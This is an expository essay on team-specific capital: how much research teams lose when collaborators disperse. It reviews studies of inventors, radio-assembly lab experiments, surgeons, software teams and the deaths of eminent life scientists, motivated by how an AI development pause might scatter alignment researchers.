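# Knowledge held by research teams and what is lost when collaborators disperse

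## What a team can know that its members do not

Team-specific capital is the economists' term for the skills, habits and shared knowledge that make people more productive with their present collaborators than with equally able strangers. Most of the research on it concerns inventors and scientists, because patents and papers record who worked with whom. The idea also bears on AI policy, because a pause in AI development (a deliberate halt or slowdown in the training of more capable frontier models) could scatter the small teams that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

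Suppose six alignment researchers work together for three years and then take jobs with six different employers. All of them stay in the field, and none forgets anything. What, if anything, has the field lost?

The six may have lost nothing when they dispersed. Every fact, skill and hunch they had on their last day together is still known to at least one of them, and competent people find new colleagues. But some of what they could do may have depended on having one another within reach. In that case the loss is real, even though nobody can name a fact that has vanished. Which of these is true is an empirical question, and deciding what would count as evidence takes some care.

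### Defining the loss

The value of team-specific capital is the intact team's yearly output minus the yearly output of the same people, with the same resources, after each has joined a group of equally able strangers. If the six also lost their computing budget, we could learn little about teamwork from a drop in output, and if their new colleagues were weaker than the old ones, the drop would partly reflect that.

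Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, distinguish team-specific capital from general human capital, which makes a person more productive at any employer, and firm-specific capital, which makes a person more productive with any colleague, present or future, inside one firm. An alignment researcher who knows how to train a model has general human capital. Knowing whose approval an experiment needs at her current employer is firm-specific. Knowing that a certain colleague says "interesting" when he means "wrong" is team-specific, and is no use to her once they stop working together.

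An invented example shows how to tell firm-specific from team-specific human capital. Suppose each of the six produces 10 units of useful research a year with the old team at the old employer. If the whole team moves to a new employer with the same equipment, each produces 9, so the lost unit was firm-specific. If they all stay at the old employer but each works with five equally able strangers, each produces 8, so the 2 lost units were team-specific. If the six go to six different employers and the two losses simply add up, each produces 7, which is what general human capital yields by itself. The team-specific loss is 6 × 2 = 12 units a year out of 60. Someone who compared only output before and after the break-up would see a drop of 18 units and attribute too much of it to the loss of the team.

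The 12 units are a yearly rate, which should fall as people get used to their new colleagues. If the gap closes evenly, the total loss is 12 units over two years or 48 over eight, so the speed of rebuilding matters as much as the size of the initial drop. That speed depends on where the capital came from, and Jaravel and colleagues contrast two accounts. On the "match" account, some people simply suit each other, and the loss ends when a researcher finds another good fit. On the "experience" account, partners learn to work together over several projects, so a researcher starts near zero even with an ideal replacement.

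Nothing in the definition guarantees a positive number, either. Six people who have stopped challenging each other's assumptions might do better work among strangers.

### What the capital might consist of

One candidate is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and often cannot. For example, a good experimenter senses that a training run is going wrong before the measurements show it. Most tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who keeps it when the team disperses. The part specific to the team is what two people hold jointly, as when one sketches tests in a private shorthand that only the other can turn into working code.

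Transactive memory is a group's shared knowledge of which member knows what. Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel introduced the concept in 1985. *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013), a philosophical analysis, describes the system as the members' individual memories plus the communication through which the group encodes, stores and retrieves information. A couple has a small transactive memory system if one partner remembers birthdays and the other remembers tax deadlines. In a research team, such a system lets members ask one another instead of each learning everything.

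Scholars disagree about whether a group can have a memory of its own. Suppose two people each recall 10 items from a list, and 6 of the items are the same. Together they have 14, more than either has alone, but they could have written their lists in separate rooms. A group that recalls more than its best member may therefore only be combining what its members remember separately. *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups* (2018), a review of research on couples and similar groups, lists measuring genuine emergence among the core difficulties of Wegner's theory. In *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, the philosopher Bryce Huebner offers only a "limited defense" of the phenomenon, based on research into episodic memory, the memory of particular events.

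The six researchers can suffer a loss even without a group mind, though. After the break-up, each of them still knows which former colleague understands the statistics, but that knowledge is no longer useful because the colleague now works somewhere else and may not be free to answer.

Trust plausibly affects what people are willing to show each other. A researcher will take a half-finished and probably mistaken idea to colleagues who have seen her earlier mistakes, but may keep it from people she met last month. Besides trust, Jaravel and colleagues name reduced moral hazard as a way that team-specific capital helps a team innovate. Moral hazard here is the temptation to slack when one's partners cannot see how hard one is working, and a person who expects to do many more projects with the same partners has a reason to resist it.

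A team may share a sense of which ideas have already failed. Suppose one member remembers that a method for detecting deception in a model did not work, and another remembers that the test data that month contained an error. Together they know that the method deserves a second try, which neither would know alone. If they separate, the first tells her new colleagues that the method fails, and the second has no reason to mention the data error. Patents and papers are a poor guide to the value of such knowledge, since an abandoned idea usually produces neither, but a decent log of failed experiments would preserve much of it.

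### Why the obvious comparison fails

Researchers who collaborate a lot publish more than researchers who work alone, but this difference does not by itself measure the value of teams, because productive people attract collaborators. They have grants to pay students and a reputation that brings invitations, so they would have more coauthors than other people even if coauthors contributed nothing.

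Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, examined the careers of 26,876 Brazilian holders of a prestigious research fellowship. A researcher with 1% more publications had, on average, 1.3% more coauthors. To judge which influenced the other, they grouped researchers by number of publications and found that the spread of coauthor counts within each group matched a simple random model with the same average. When they grouped researchers by number of coauthors instead, the same kind of model fitted the spread of publication counts badly. They conclude that output more plausibly generates collaboration than the reverse.

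This is fairly weak evidence about the direction of causation, as Frota and colleagues acknowledge. They used career totals, so they could not see which came first, and the result is reasonably clear only in fields organised around laboratories. They also cite earlier work on economists that found a positive effect of coauthorship on output. A count of distinct coauthors measures how many people someone has worked with, not how well a stable group of six works together. Still, the reverse explanation is clearly a serious possibility, which is enough to undermine the obvious comparison.

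Looking at teams that broke up doesn't help much, because members often leave when they run out of ideas or can't stand each other, and their later output would have fallen anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem with a natural experiment, in which an outside event breaks up teams for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing. The standard example is the early death of a colleague. Frota and colleagues call designs of this type considerably more decisive than their own.

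Even then, output changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the event. People age and fields go out of fashion. Economists deal with this through difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people hit by an event with the change among similar people who were not:

effect = (after − before, for those affected) − (after − before, for the comparison group)

If the affected researchers drop from 12 units to 9 while the comparison group drops from 12 to 11, the estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2. This assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the event. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel in the years before the event.

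An inventor with forty co-inventors is more likely to lose one of them than an inventor with two, so inventors who lose a co-inventor tend to be more prolific than others. In the data that Jaravel and colleagues used, they had filed about 12 patent applications on average, compared with 2.3 among inventors in general. To find a fair comparison group, Jaravel and colleagues paired each inventor who died with a living one of the same age and the same number of applications, then used the living inventor's collaborators.

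### Losing a person and losing a tie

A good natural experiment can isolate the effect of a researcher's death, but a death does more than one kind of damage. It removes the researcher's own knowledge and ends all her working relationships. Jaravel and colleagues use the term "person-specific capital" for the possibility that someone is irreplaceable to everyone who ever worked with them, whatever the team. An estimate based on deaths can mix this effect with the value of the partnership itself, unless the researchers find a way to separate the two.

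A team disperses when its members stop working together, though they are still alive and may go on working separately. Each member keeps what they know, and dispersal ends only the ties between them. Two members can resume their tie through a phone call or when somebody hires them both again.

The number of broken ties differs as well. Six people form 15 pairs.

| What happens to the team of six | People whose own knowledge disappears | Ties cut, out of 15 | Can the ties resume? |
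|---|---|---|---|
| One member dies | 1 | 5 | No |
| One member moves away | 0 | Up to 5 | Yes |
| The whole team disperses | 0 | Up to 15 | Yes |

If one member of a six-person team dies, each of the five survivors loses one partner and keeps four. They can divide up the dead colleague's work, and a newcomer can learn the team's habits from people who still practise them. If all six disperse, each loses all five partners, and a newcomer has no team to join.

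An estimate from deaths may overstate the loss from dispersal, because it includes the loss of a person and because the separation is permanent. It may also understate the loss, because it usually measures the effect of one broken tie in a network that is otherwise intact. Jaravel and colleagues excluded inventors who had lost more than one co-inventor, so their study covers only single losses. They found that survivors suffered more when they had worked with the dead inventor as a group, and they suggest that each survivor's loss then feeds back on the others. This is weak evidence that breaking all the ties at once might do more harm than the sum of the separate losses, since only one person was missing in each case. The loss from dispersal therefore can't be estimated by multiplying the loss from one death by the number of people in the team.

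A co-inventor's death lowered the survivors' citation-weighted patents in the study by Jaravel and colleagues, but a co-inventor's move to another part of the United States raised output in Sharoni's *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity* (2023). Sharoni followed about 300,000 inventors between 1990 and 2022 and identified 49,902 who moved. Compared with a matched group, the inventors left behind applied for about 9% more patents a year, and citations to their work rose by almost 15%.

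Sharoni's explanation is that a colleague is both a partner in joint work and a source of information, and that a move can weaken the first role while improving the second. Before the move, 4.4% of those who stayed had a collaborator in the mover's destination. Afterwards 19.6% did, and 11.3% had one there other than the mover. The stayers also began to cite more patents from the destination. The gains appeared among people who had no earlier contacts there. Sharoni found no statistically significant effect among those who already had some, as one would expect if the gains came from new information.

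People choose when to move, and a team's recent success may bring some members better offers and the rest more funding. Sharoni matched movers with similar inventors who stayed and tested for such shared successes, but a chosen move is still a less convincing natural experiment than a death. A move is also milder than a dispersal, since one person leaves and the others may carry on together.

The result is encouraging for the six alignment researchers only if information can travel back. Some of the moves that Sharoni studied were within a single firm, where it can. It would be harder between six competing employers with confidentiality rules. Real break-ups may also be less complete than the one in the example. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that inventors who had worked together were likely to move together to a new firm when their employer failed.

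## Experiments that trained groups and then regrouped them

In a laboratory, psychologists can randomly assign people to teams and then break up every team completely. Nobody chooses to leave, everyone keeps what they know, and the equipment stays the same, so a drop in performance afterward measures team-specific capital almost directly. Psychologists began running these experiments in the 1990s to test whether the transactive memory that Wegner had described in couples also develops among people who work together.

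Wegner (1995) compared a group's memory to a network of computers and named three processes that it depends on. Directory updating is learning who knows what. Information allocation is passing new information to the person who will look after it, and retrieval coordination is planning how to find it again, starting with whoever is likely to have it. Suppose a paper on a new statistical test comes out. In a well-practised team, somebody sends it to the member who handles statistics, the others don't read it, and months later they ask her about it. If she leaves, nobody is sent the next such paper. Her new colleagues may not benefit much from her knowledge either, since they have not yet learned what to ask her.

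### The radio experiments

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) carried out the first test on work groups. They randomly assigned 90 students from undergraduate business courses to 30 same-sex groups of three. The task was to build the AM part of a radio from a kit by fitting dozens of transistors, resistors and other components into a circuit board and wiring them together. Half of the groups trained together, while in the other half each member trained alone and joined the other two only for the test.

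*Training People to Work in Groups* (Moreland, Argote and Krishnan, 1998) describes the procedure. The experimenter spent about 15 minutes demonstrating how to assemble the radio, the students practised for up to 30 minutes, and the experimenter then explained their mistakes. A week later, each group had seven minutes to write down the assembly steps together, then up to 30 minutes to build a radio without notes. The best groups won cash prizes.

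The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer assembly errors than the groups whose members had trained alone, but they were no faster. They also had less practice per person, since three people shared one radio in training while each person who trained alone had their own.

To find out why, Liang and colleagues filmed the tests and had two judges rate each group on three signs of transactive memory: whether members specialised in remembering different parts of the assembly, worked together smoothly, and trusted one another's knowledge of the radio. The judges also rated motivation and how much the members liked one another, and counted how often people said "we" rather than "I". The groups that had trained together scored higher on all three signs. They also said "we" more often, but that did not explain their advantage. When the experimenters put transactive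 memory and training method into the same statistical model, transactive memory predicted the errors and training method no longer significantly did.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than for the main result. The experimenters assigned the training at random but only observed the transactive memory. The judges watched the same session in which the errors happened, and three people who are assembling a radio well will probably look better coordinated for that reason alone. Only one of the two judges was unaware of the hypotheses and of how each group had trained.

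### Training in one group, testing in another

The follow-up experiment included a condition very like dispersal. Moreland and colleagues recruited 186 students, enough for 62 groups of three, and kept the radios and the two original conditions. In a third condition, people trained individually and then did a short team-building exercise with their future partners, writing a quiz for choosing student mentors. In the fourth, people trained in groups, learned at the end of the session that they would not stay together, and took the test a week later in new groups, arranged so that no two people who had trained together were in the same one.

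| How people trained | Partners at the test | Felt like a group | Thought partners knew their skills | Recall and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | The same people | More | More | Best |
| Individually | People who had practised in the same room without talking | Less | Less | Worse |
| Individually, then team-building | The people from the exercise | More | Less | Worse |
| Together | People from other training groups | Less | Less | Worse |

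As before, groups that trained together and stayed together recalled more and made fewer errors than all the others, but were no faster. The other three conditions did not differ significantly from one another. The team-building exercise made people feel that they belonged to a group but did not improve how well they built the radios.

The regrouped students had received the same training as the best groups and differed only in having lost their partners. The gap in performance between the two is the team-specific capital that three people build up in half an hour of joint practice. The whole advantage of training together seems to have disappeared when the students separated, and whatever they had learned about group work in general was no measurable help with new partners. They still did about as well as people who had trained individually, so losing their team left them no worse off than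 if they had never had one.

The size of the gap is harder to determine, because Moreland and colleagues report which differences were statistically significant but not how many more errors the regrouped students made. The three weaker conditions did "about as well" as one another, but with only about 15 groups in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference among them.

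In some ways this dispersal was mild. Every student had watched the whole demonstration, so no part of the procedure was known to only one person. If two people who had concentrated on the wiring ended up in the same new group, they still had some idea of where the components went. Members of a research team that has divided its work for three years are much more specialised, and may find gaps in a new team that nobody can fill. But the experiment was also harsh, because the new groups had only one session to recall the procedure and build the radio. It measured the initial drop and didn't show how quickly strangers would have caught up if they had built more radios together.

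### Can a written record replace the shared experience?

People who train together also practice talking to one another, which might explain the results without transactive memory. Moreland and Myaskovsky tested this possibility in *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training* (2000), again using radios. As before, some groups trained together and others apart. In a new condition, people trained apart but then received written information about one another's skills at the task. These groups performed about as well as those that had trained together, and better than those that had trained apart without this information.

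So at least for this task, people needed to know who was good at what, and they could learn that from a sheet of paper without the shared experience. This supports the transactive memory explanation better than the videotapes do, because here the experimenters told people who knew what, instead of inferring from their behaviour that they knew it.

This is also encouraging for anyone hoping to limit the damage from dispersal, but the information in this experiment described people who were present, while a directory that six researchers write before they separate describes people who will soon work elsewhere. The directory may be more useful for quickly showing each new employer what its new researcher is good at.

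Skill at building a radio is also easy to describe. An experimenter can watch someone for half an hour and record that she places components well but wires them badly. It may take years to learn whether a colleague has good judgement about which experiments are worth running, and a written assessment of that judgement would be vague or tactful. The written information in the experiment replaced a short acquaintance, so the result is only weak evidence that such information could replace a long one.

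General training in teamwork may also speed up the rebuilding. In *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance*, Prichard and Ashleigh (2007) found that teams trained in problem-solving, interpersonal relationships, goal setting and role allocation developed more transactive memory and performed better than teams without this training. Moreland and colleagues had taken the poor performance of the regrouped students as evidence that such training is unlikely to succeed. The two findings are compatible because the regrouped students had only practised a task in a group, and nobody had taught them how to find out what a new partner knows.

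Later work mostly agrees with the first radio experiment. Lewis and Herndon's (2011) review reports that laboratory and field studies consistently found better performance in groups with stronger transactive memory. These studies include Austin's *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003), which examined mature, continuing groups because the earlier evidence came from temporary ones, and Lewis's *Knowledge and performance in knowledge-worker teams* (2004), which followed 64 consulting teams of MBA students. Consulting is much closer to research than radio assembly. But the studies of existing groups mostly compare teams that also differ in other ways, and a team that performs well has more reason to stay together and more opportunity to learn who knows what. Random regrouping therefore gives better evidence about cause, although the task is much less interesting.

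### Surgeons who operate at several hospitals

Outside the laboratory, a good test needs people who do the same work with different colleagues at about the same time. Many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania did this in the 1990s, working as contractors at two or more hospitals, while the nurses, technicians and anaesthetists generally worked for one. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Huckman and Pisano used this arrangement to test whether a surgeon's performance carries over from one hospital to another.

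Huckman and Pisano's working paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons split their time between hospitals. Huckman and Pisano estimated how the number of operations a surgeon performed in one quarter predicted whether a patient would die in hospital in the next. They adjusted for the patient's age and illness and for the surgeon's and hospital's previous death rates.

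One standard deviation more practice at the same hospital, or about 18 extra operations a quarter, was associated with a fall of roughly 0.3 percentage points in the risk of death, from a baseline of 1.8%. One standard deviation more practice at other hospitals, or about 10 operations, was associated with a fall of about 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the benefit of practice was mostly specific to the hospital where the surgeon gained it.

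Huckman and Pisano illustrate this with a few surgeons whom they picked for their large contrasts. Since some surgeons take sicker patients, the comparison uses a risk-adjusted death rate:

risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate ÷ rate expected from the patients' condition) × state average

One surgeon had a risk-adjusted death rate of 0.7% at the hospital where he did 143 operations in 1995, and 3.6% at the hospital where he did 74. The unadjusted counts were about one death at the first and five at the second, so chance could account for much of the difference in any single case. The regression is more persuasive because it draws on all the surgeons.

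Influence, rather than familiarity with colleagues, might explain the pattern, because a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may be able to demand the best anaesthetist and nurses. Huckman and Pisano tried to account for this by including each surgeon's share of all the bypass operations at the hospital in their analysis. Practice at the same hospital still predicted fewer deaths, though the estimated benefit of those 18 operations fell to 0.26 points. The difference between practice there and practice elsewhere became much less certain, since a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 13% of the time even if there were no real difference. They describe their evidence for familiarity as preliminary, which seems right.

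The study also does not isolate the effect of the team. A surgeon who goes to another hospital works with different staff, equipment and routines, and Huckman and Pisano leave open which of these matters. They measured a mixture of firm-specific and team-specific capital, like the combined loss in the invented example of the six alignment researchers. The surgeons also had not lost their teams, but worked with some of them less often.

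*Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Chen, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of the team, because it measures the history between particular doctors, which a surgeon's caseload at a hospital reflects only indirectly. Chen used insurance claims from Medicare, the American public programme that mainly covers older people, to study two heart procedures. She measured how much the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who looked after the patient during the hospital stay. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10–14%. Patients also used fewer medical resources, so higher spending does not explain the better survival.

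### Software teams inside one firm

Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, studied teams at Wipro, a software services company based in Bangalore. Wipro assembled a team for each project and then moved its members to other projects, so almost every team included some people who had worked together before and some who had not. The study measured a team's familiarity as roughly the average number of times each pair of members had previously worked together. For example, a four-person team contains six pairs, so if the counts for those pairs add up to 12, the team's familiarity is 2.

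*The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) reports on 1,004 projects involving 11,376 employees. When team familiarity over the previous three years was 50% higher, teams produced 19% fewer defects and strayed 30% less from their budgets. Familiarity predicted performance better than the individual experience of either the team members or the project managers.

The study by Huckman and colleagues is better evidence about teams than the surgeon study because everyone in it had the same employer. Familiarity with other team members predicted performance, but years at the firm did not consistently do so, so the benefit seems specific to the team rather than the firm.

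The Wipro data can't rule out that managers kept good teams together. If managers give new projects to teams that finished the last one on time, familiar teams will tend to perform better even if familiarity itself has no effect. The radio experiments avoid this problem by assigning students at random. They show that losing one's partners can cause worse performance, and the Wipro data suggest that this also matters among professionals doing real work. But it would be a mistake to apply the percentages directly to a dispersed team. When six people join six groups of strangers, their familiarity with their teammates falls to zero, and the effect of a 50% change may not extend that far.

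In *Unpacking Team Familiarity* (2012), Staats found that familiarity gained while working in the same place helped teams at Wipro perform significantly better than familiarity gained at a distance. Former colleagues who continue to collaborate by video call may therefore preserve some of their team-specific capital but add to it more slowly. Huckman and Staats describe another Wipro study, in which teams whose members had diverse experience generally did worse than others, but very familiar teams were able to use that diversity to do better. Familiarity may matter for the same reason in a small research group that combines, say, a mathematician with an engineer, who might help each other less in their first month than in their third year.

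### From assembling radios to doing research

A radio kit has one correct layout, and someone in the group usually remembers each part of it, so the group has to find that person and believe her. In research, nobody may know the answer, and it can be hard to work out what kind of knowledge would help. Transactive memory could therefore be more valuable in research, since knowing who might have an idea is especially useful when a problem is unexpected. It could also be less valuable, because a team that always takes its statistical questions to the same person will never hear how someone else would have approached them.

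Huckman and Staats also caution that much of the research on familiarity concerns sophisticated but fairly routine work, such as surgery, auditing and flying aircraft. In creative work, they suggest, a newcomer's fresh perspective may matter more than the trust between old colleagues. *The Paradox of Familiarity*, a Georgia Tech account of recent research on product development by Ramachandran, Tereyagoglu and Unal, describes a similar tension between the pleasure of working with people one knows and the needs of innovation.

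Huckman and Pisano cite studies in which longer acquaintance improved performance at first and then harmed it, including Katz (1982), which studied project groups in research and development. Huckman and Staats report a similar pattern in professional basketball, where familiar teams made fewer bad passes but very familiar ones made more errors, perhaps because opponents could predict their moves. If research teams follow this pattern, dispersal would considerably harm a team that had worked together for three years but might help one that had worked together for fifteen.

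The tasks were also short, and the students had known their partners for less than an hour when the experimenters separated them. That was enough time to learn who was careful with the wiring, but not to develop a private shorthand, a shared history of failed ideas or a settled habit of showing one another unfinished work. The radio experiments therefore don't measure what a research team gains from these, and they could underestimate the loss by a lot, since studies of inventors suggest that team-specific capital grows with years of collaboration. But they could equally exaggerate the lasting damage, because the students had only one short session with their new partners, while a researcher who changes jobs has years to get used to hers.

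The finding that carries over best to scientists is that equally trained people performed worse because they had lost their partners, even though they had forgotten nothing and lost no equipment. The size and duration of this loss among scientists can't be estimated from radio errors or software defects, only from data on scientists who lost longtime collaborators.

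## Deaths of eminent life scientists

PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, lists each paper's authors, providing a detailed record of life scientists' collaborations. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) used this record to follow the coauthors of 112 eminent US researchers who died suddenly. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. The 2008 working paper of the same title gives the method and results in full.

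### The stars and their coauthors

Azoulay and colleagues began with a list of 10,349 elite life scientists, roughly 5% of the profession. Each had at least one mark of distinction, such as very large grants, very many citations, membership of the National Academy of Sciences or a major prize for young researchers. Of these scientists, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. The researchers excluded 136 whose colleagues could have expected the death, usually because of cancer. Among the remaining 112, the most common cause of death was a heart attack, and several died in plane crashes or while scuba diving.

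Because nobody could prepare for these deaths, they make a good natural experiment.

Azoulay and colleagues identified the coauthors by matching the names on each star's papers with a roster of all faculty at American medical schools. They kept the 5,267 coauthors whose names matched only one person on the roster, about 47 per star. The roster excludes graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, so most of the people who worked at the bench in the stars' own laboratories are missing. About 8% of the coauthors had trained with the star and later joined a faculty.

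"Coauthor" covers a wide range of relationships. One of the 112 was Jeffrey Isner, a pioneer of gene therapy for blocked arteries, who died of a heart attack at 54. He had written 62 papers with one colleague at Tufts and only one with another. The second case is much more typical, since half of the coauthors in the study had written only one paper with the star. On average, their last joint paper had appeared nine years before the death, and only 12% of coauthors worked at the same institution as the star when he or she died.

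Azoulay and colleagues matched each of 5,064 of the coauthors with a counterpart whose star was still alive. The two had finished their degrees at about the same time, published similar amounts, and written a similar number of papers with their stars, equally long ago. Their stars had similar numbers of citations. The two groups' output had followed the same path before the deaths, as difference-in-differences requires.

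The measure of output is the number of papers a coauthor published in a year, with each paper weighted by its journal's impact factor, which reflects how often the journal's average article is cited. One paper in a journal with an impact factor of 10 counts as much as five papers in a journal with a factor of 2. The adjustment is crude because a forgettable paper counts as much as the best paper in the same issue.

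### How much output fell, and when

Azoulay and colleagues estimated the effect with a model of the form

expected output = exp(b × after death + age + calendar year + constant for each pair)

where "after death" is 0 up to the year in which the star died and 1 from the following year. The age and year terms account for the usual course of a career and the general growth of publishing. The constant accounts for anything about a coauthor and star that doesn't change, such as the coauthor's training. A coefficient b corresponds to a change of e^b − 1, so b = −0.086 means a fall of 8.2%.

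That estimate covers all papers and uses the matched comparison group. Without the group, the fall was 8.8%. Some decline is expected, because collaborators can no longer write new papers with the star who died. But when Azoulay and colleagues counted only papers written without the star, output still fell by 5.3% with the comparison group and 5.5% without it.

A linear version of the analysis divides the loss into papers written with the star and papers written without. Coauthors had been publishing about 19 impact-weighted papers a year and lost 1.53 of them. Papers written without the star made up 0.98 of that loss, or about 64%. So the average coauthor wrote less with other people too, rather than writing more with them to make up for the missing partner.

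Azoulay and colleagues had citation counts for individual articles by the 2,852 people in the study who were themselves on the elite list. The number of papers these people published fell by about 7% overall, while the number that ended up among the most cited 1% fell by about 15%.

The loss also grew year by year, becoming statistically significant only three to four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues followed output for 15 years or more after some of the deaths and saw no recovery. Grief would probably have caused an early drop that faded. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors take a few years to use up the star's last ideas, and that they may not feel the absence until they next apply for a grant, since grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, typically run for three to five years.

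Some of the delay is the time it takes to publish. The dead scientists' papers kept appearing at nearly the usual rate in the year after their deaths, because coauthors saw them through publication, and output fell by about 63% only in the second year. Publication lags could therefore hide an immediate drop in productivity for a year or two, but they can't explain a loss that was still growing after that.

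This timing fits poorly with an explanation based on team-specific capital, which would predict an early drop in the coauthors' output and then a recovery, neither of which occurred.

To check that the method doesn't produce such losses by itself, Azoulay and colleagues assigned invented death dates to the comparison coauthors' living stars. The estimated effect of these invented deaths was zero.

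### What the coauthors had lost

A star might help coauthors through skills their joint projects need, influence over money and jobs, or ideas. Azoulay and colleagues could not observe any of these directly, so they asked which coauthors lost the most. Each explanation predicts the largest losses for a different group. The percentages below are derived from their coefficients.

| Group of coauthors | Fall in output | Fall in the comparison group | Is the difference statistically significant? |
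|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote 10 or more papers with the star | 9.7% | 7.3% (one or two papers) | No |
| Wrote 3–9 papers with the star | 11.3% | 7.3% (one or two papers) | No |
| Wrote a paper with the star in the last three years | 10.3% | 8.3% | No |
| Star was among the most central in the coauthor network | 9.3% | 6.5% | No |
| Had trained with the star | 3.0% | 8.2% | No |
| Star was among the best funded | 9.2% | 6.8% | No |
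| Worked at the same institution | 4.9% | 8.8% | No |
| Worked on very similar topics | 16.6% | 6.5% | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Star was among the most cited | 11.0% | 3.3% | Only at the 10% level |
| Appeared only in the middle of joint author lists | None | 9.0% | Only at the 10% level |

The star's close and recent coauthors lost slightly more output than other coauthors, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Close coauthors also seem to have found replacements. Their output without the star rose by about 6%, although this estimate is imprecise and the increase made up for only part of their loss. A gap in a working team should most hurt the people still working with the star, so Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of replacing the star's skills in ongoing projects can't fully explain the results.

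Azoulay and colleagues also tested whether the stars' influence explained the losses, since many life scientists suspect that grants depend on whom one knows. They found no evidence that it did. Coauthors did not lose more when the star had recently sat on an NIH review panel or had coauthors who did. But only about five of the 112 stars had sat on such a panel in their last five years, so the test of the stars' own panel membership is very weak.

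A star can also be useful as a go-between. If a geneticist in Boston and a surgeon in Houston have never met but have both written papers with the same star, the star is on the shortest chain of coauthors between them. A scientist on many such chains is central to the network. Coauthors of the most central stars lost somewhat more than coauthors of other stars, though again the difference could be due to chance. Mohnen later examined knowledge spillovers among medical scientists in a working paper whose title, *Stars and Brokers*, refers to this role.

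The results for former trainees are harder to interpret. If mentors keep finding money and jobs for the people they trained, those people should lose a lot when the mentor dies, but their estimated loss was smaller than that of other collaborators. Even a larger loss would not have shown that favours were the cause, since mentors can also keep providing ideas. Azoulay and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not test whether stars had influence with journal editors.

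Coauthors of exceptionally well-funded stars did not lose significantly more than coauthors of other stars, but coauthors of exceptionally cited stars lost 11.0%, compared with 3.3% for the rest. If citations are a fair guide to the quality of a scientist's ideas, this suggests that the stars' ideas mattered more than their grants.

### The overlap of topics

The most important test concerns how similar the coauthor's research was to the star's. Indexers at the National Library of Medicine label every article in PubMed with terms from a list of about 25,000, ranging from "Humans" to the names of particular pieces of DNA. Azoulay and colleagues took the papers that the two scientists had written apart from each other in the star's last five years, and calculated

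overlap = terms that appear on both scientists' papers ÷ all terms on the coauthor's papers

They illustrate the measure with Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, rivals who shared a Nobel Prize in 1977 and did not work together during the five years in question. Guillemin's papers carried 220 different terms, of which 147 also appeared on Schally's, so his overlap with Schally was 147 ÷ 220, or 0.67. Schally had published on far more subjects, and his papers carried 534 terms, so his overlap with Guillemin was only 0.28. The measure therefore shows how much of one scientist's research is on subjects the other also studies, whether or not they collaborate.

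Coauthors in the top quarter of this measure lost much more than the others. For the lower three quarters, the coefficient was −0.067, and the top quarter had an additional −0.115. In this model the coefficients add up before one converts them to a percentage:

lower three quarters: e^(−0.067) − 1 = −6.5%

top quarter: e^(−0.067 − 0.115) − 1 = e^(−0.182) − 1 = −16.6%

The working paper's text gives the fall in the top quarter as 12.2%, which doesn't follow from these coefficients. That figure equals e^(0.115) − 1, so it probably comes from the additional coefficient alone, with the sign reversed. With the correct sign, the additional loss is 10.9%. The error understates the result, because people who worked on the star's own topics lost about two and a half times as much as everyone else.

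This is also the only difference in the table that is statistically significant at the 5% level, and only barely, since the estimate is about twice its standard error. Anyone who makes ten comparisons has a fair chance of finding one like it by luck. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the larger losses among coauthors of highly cited stars.

In the life sciences, the first author has usually done most of the work, the last author runs the laboratory, and those in the middle have contributed less. Azoulay and colleagues identified coauthors who had only ever appeared with the star when both were in the middle of the list, and who may hardly have known the star. These coauthors had no net loss after the star died. They were only 7.5% of the sample, but the result is what one would expect if coauthors learned from stars through real contact.

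Sharing a building with the scientist who died made no measurable difference to how the death affected a collaborator. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a university may compensate nearby colleagues, for example with laboratory space or a new appointment, which could hide a greater loss of ideas among them.

They interpret this as the loss of a source of ideas to an "invisible college", an older sociological term for researchers who work on the same questions in different places and keep in touch. They rightly call their case circumstantial, because the star's death could also have made a whole topic less fashionable. That would have done the most harm to people whose work overlapped most with the star's, even if they had never learned anything from the star.

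### Weak evidence about teams

What coauthors lost, on this account, was mostly person-specific capital, which survives when a team disperses.

The study can't show that team-specific capital matters little, even though close coauthors did not lose significantly more than casual ones. Only about 5% of the coauthors had written ten or more papers with the star, so the estimate for this group is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an additional loss of about 15% to an advantage of about 11%, a range that includes a large loss of team-specific capital.

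The sample is also badly suited to the question. Most of the coauthors were professors with their own laboratories, and many had not written anything with the star for years. A life scientist's team is mainly the students, technicians and postdoctoral researchers in one laboratory, and the study leaves out nearly all of them. Azoulay and colleagues describe their results as spillovers between laboratories. They also predicted that the deaths of less distinguished coauthors would not have effects of similar size, but later research on the deaths of ordinary patent inventors has called that into question.

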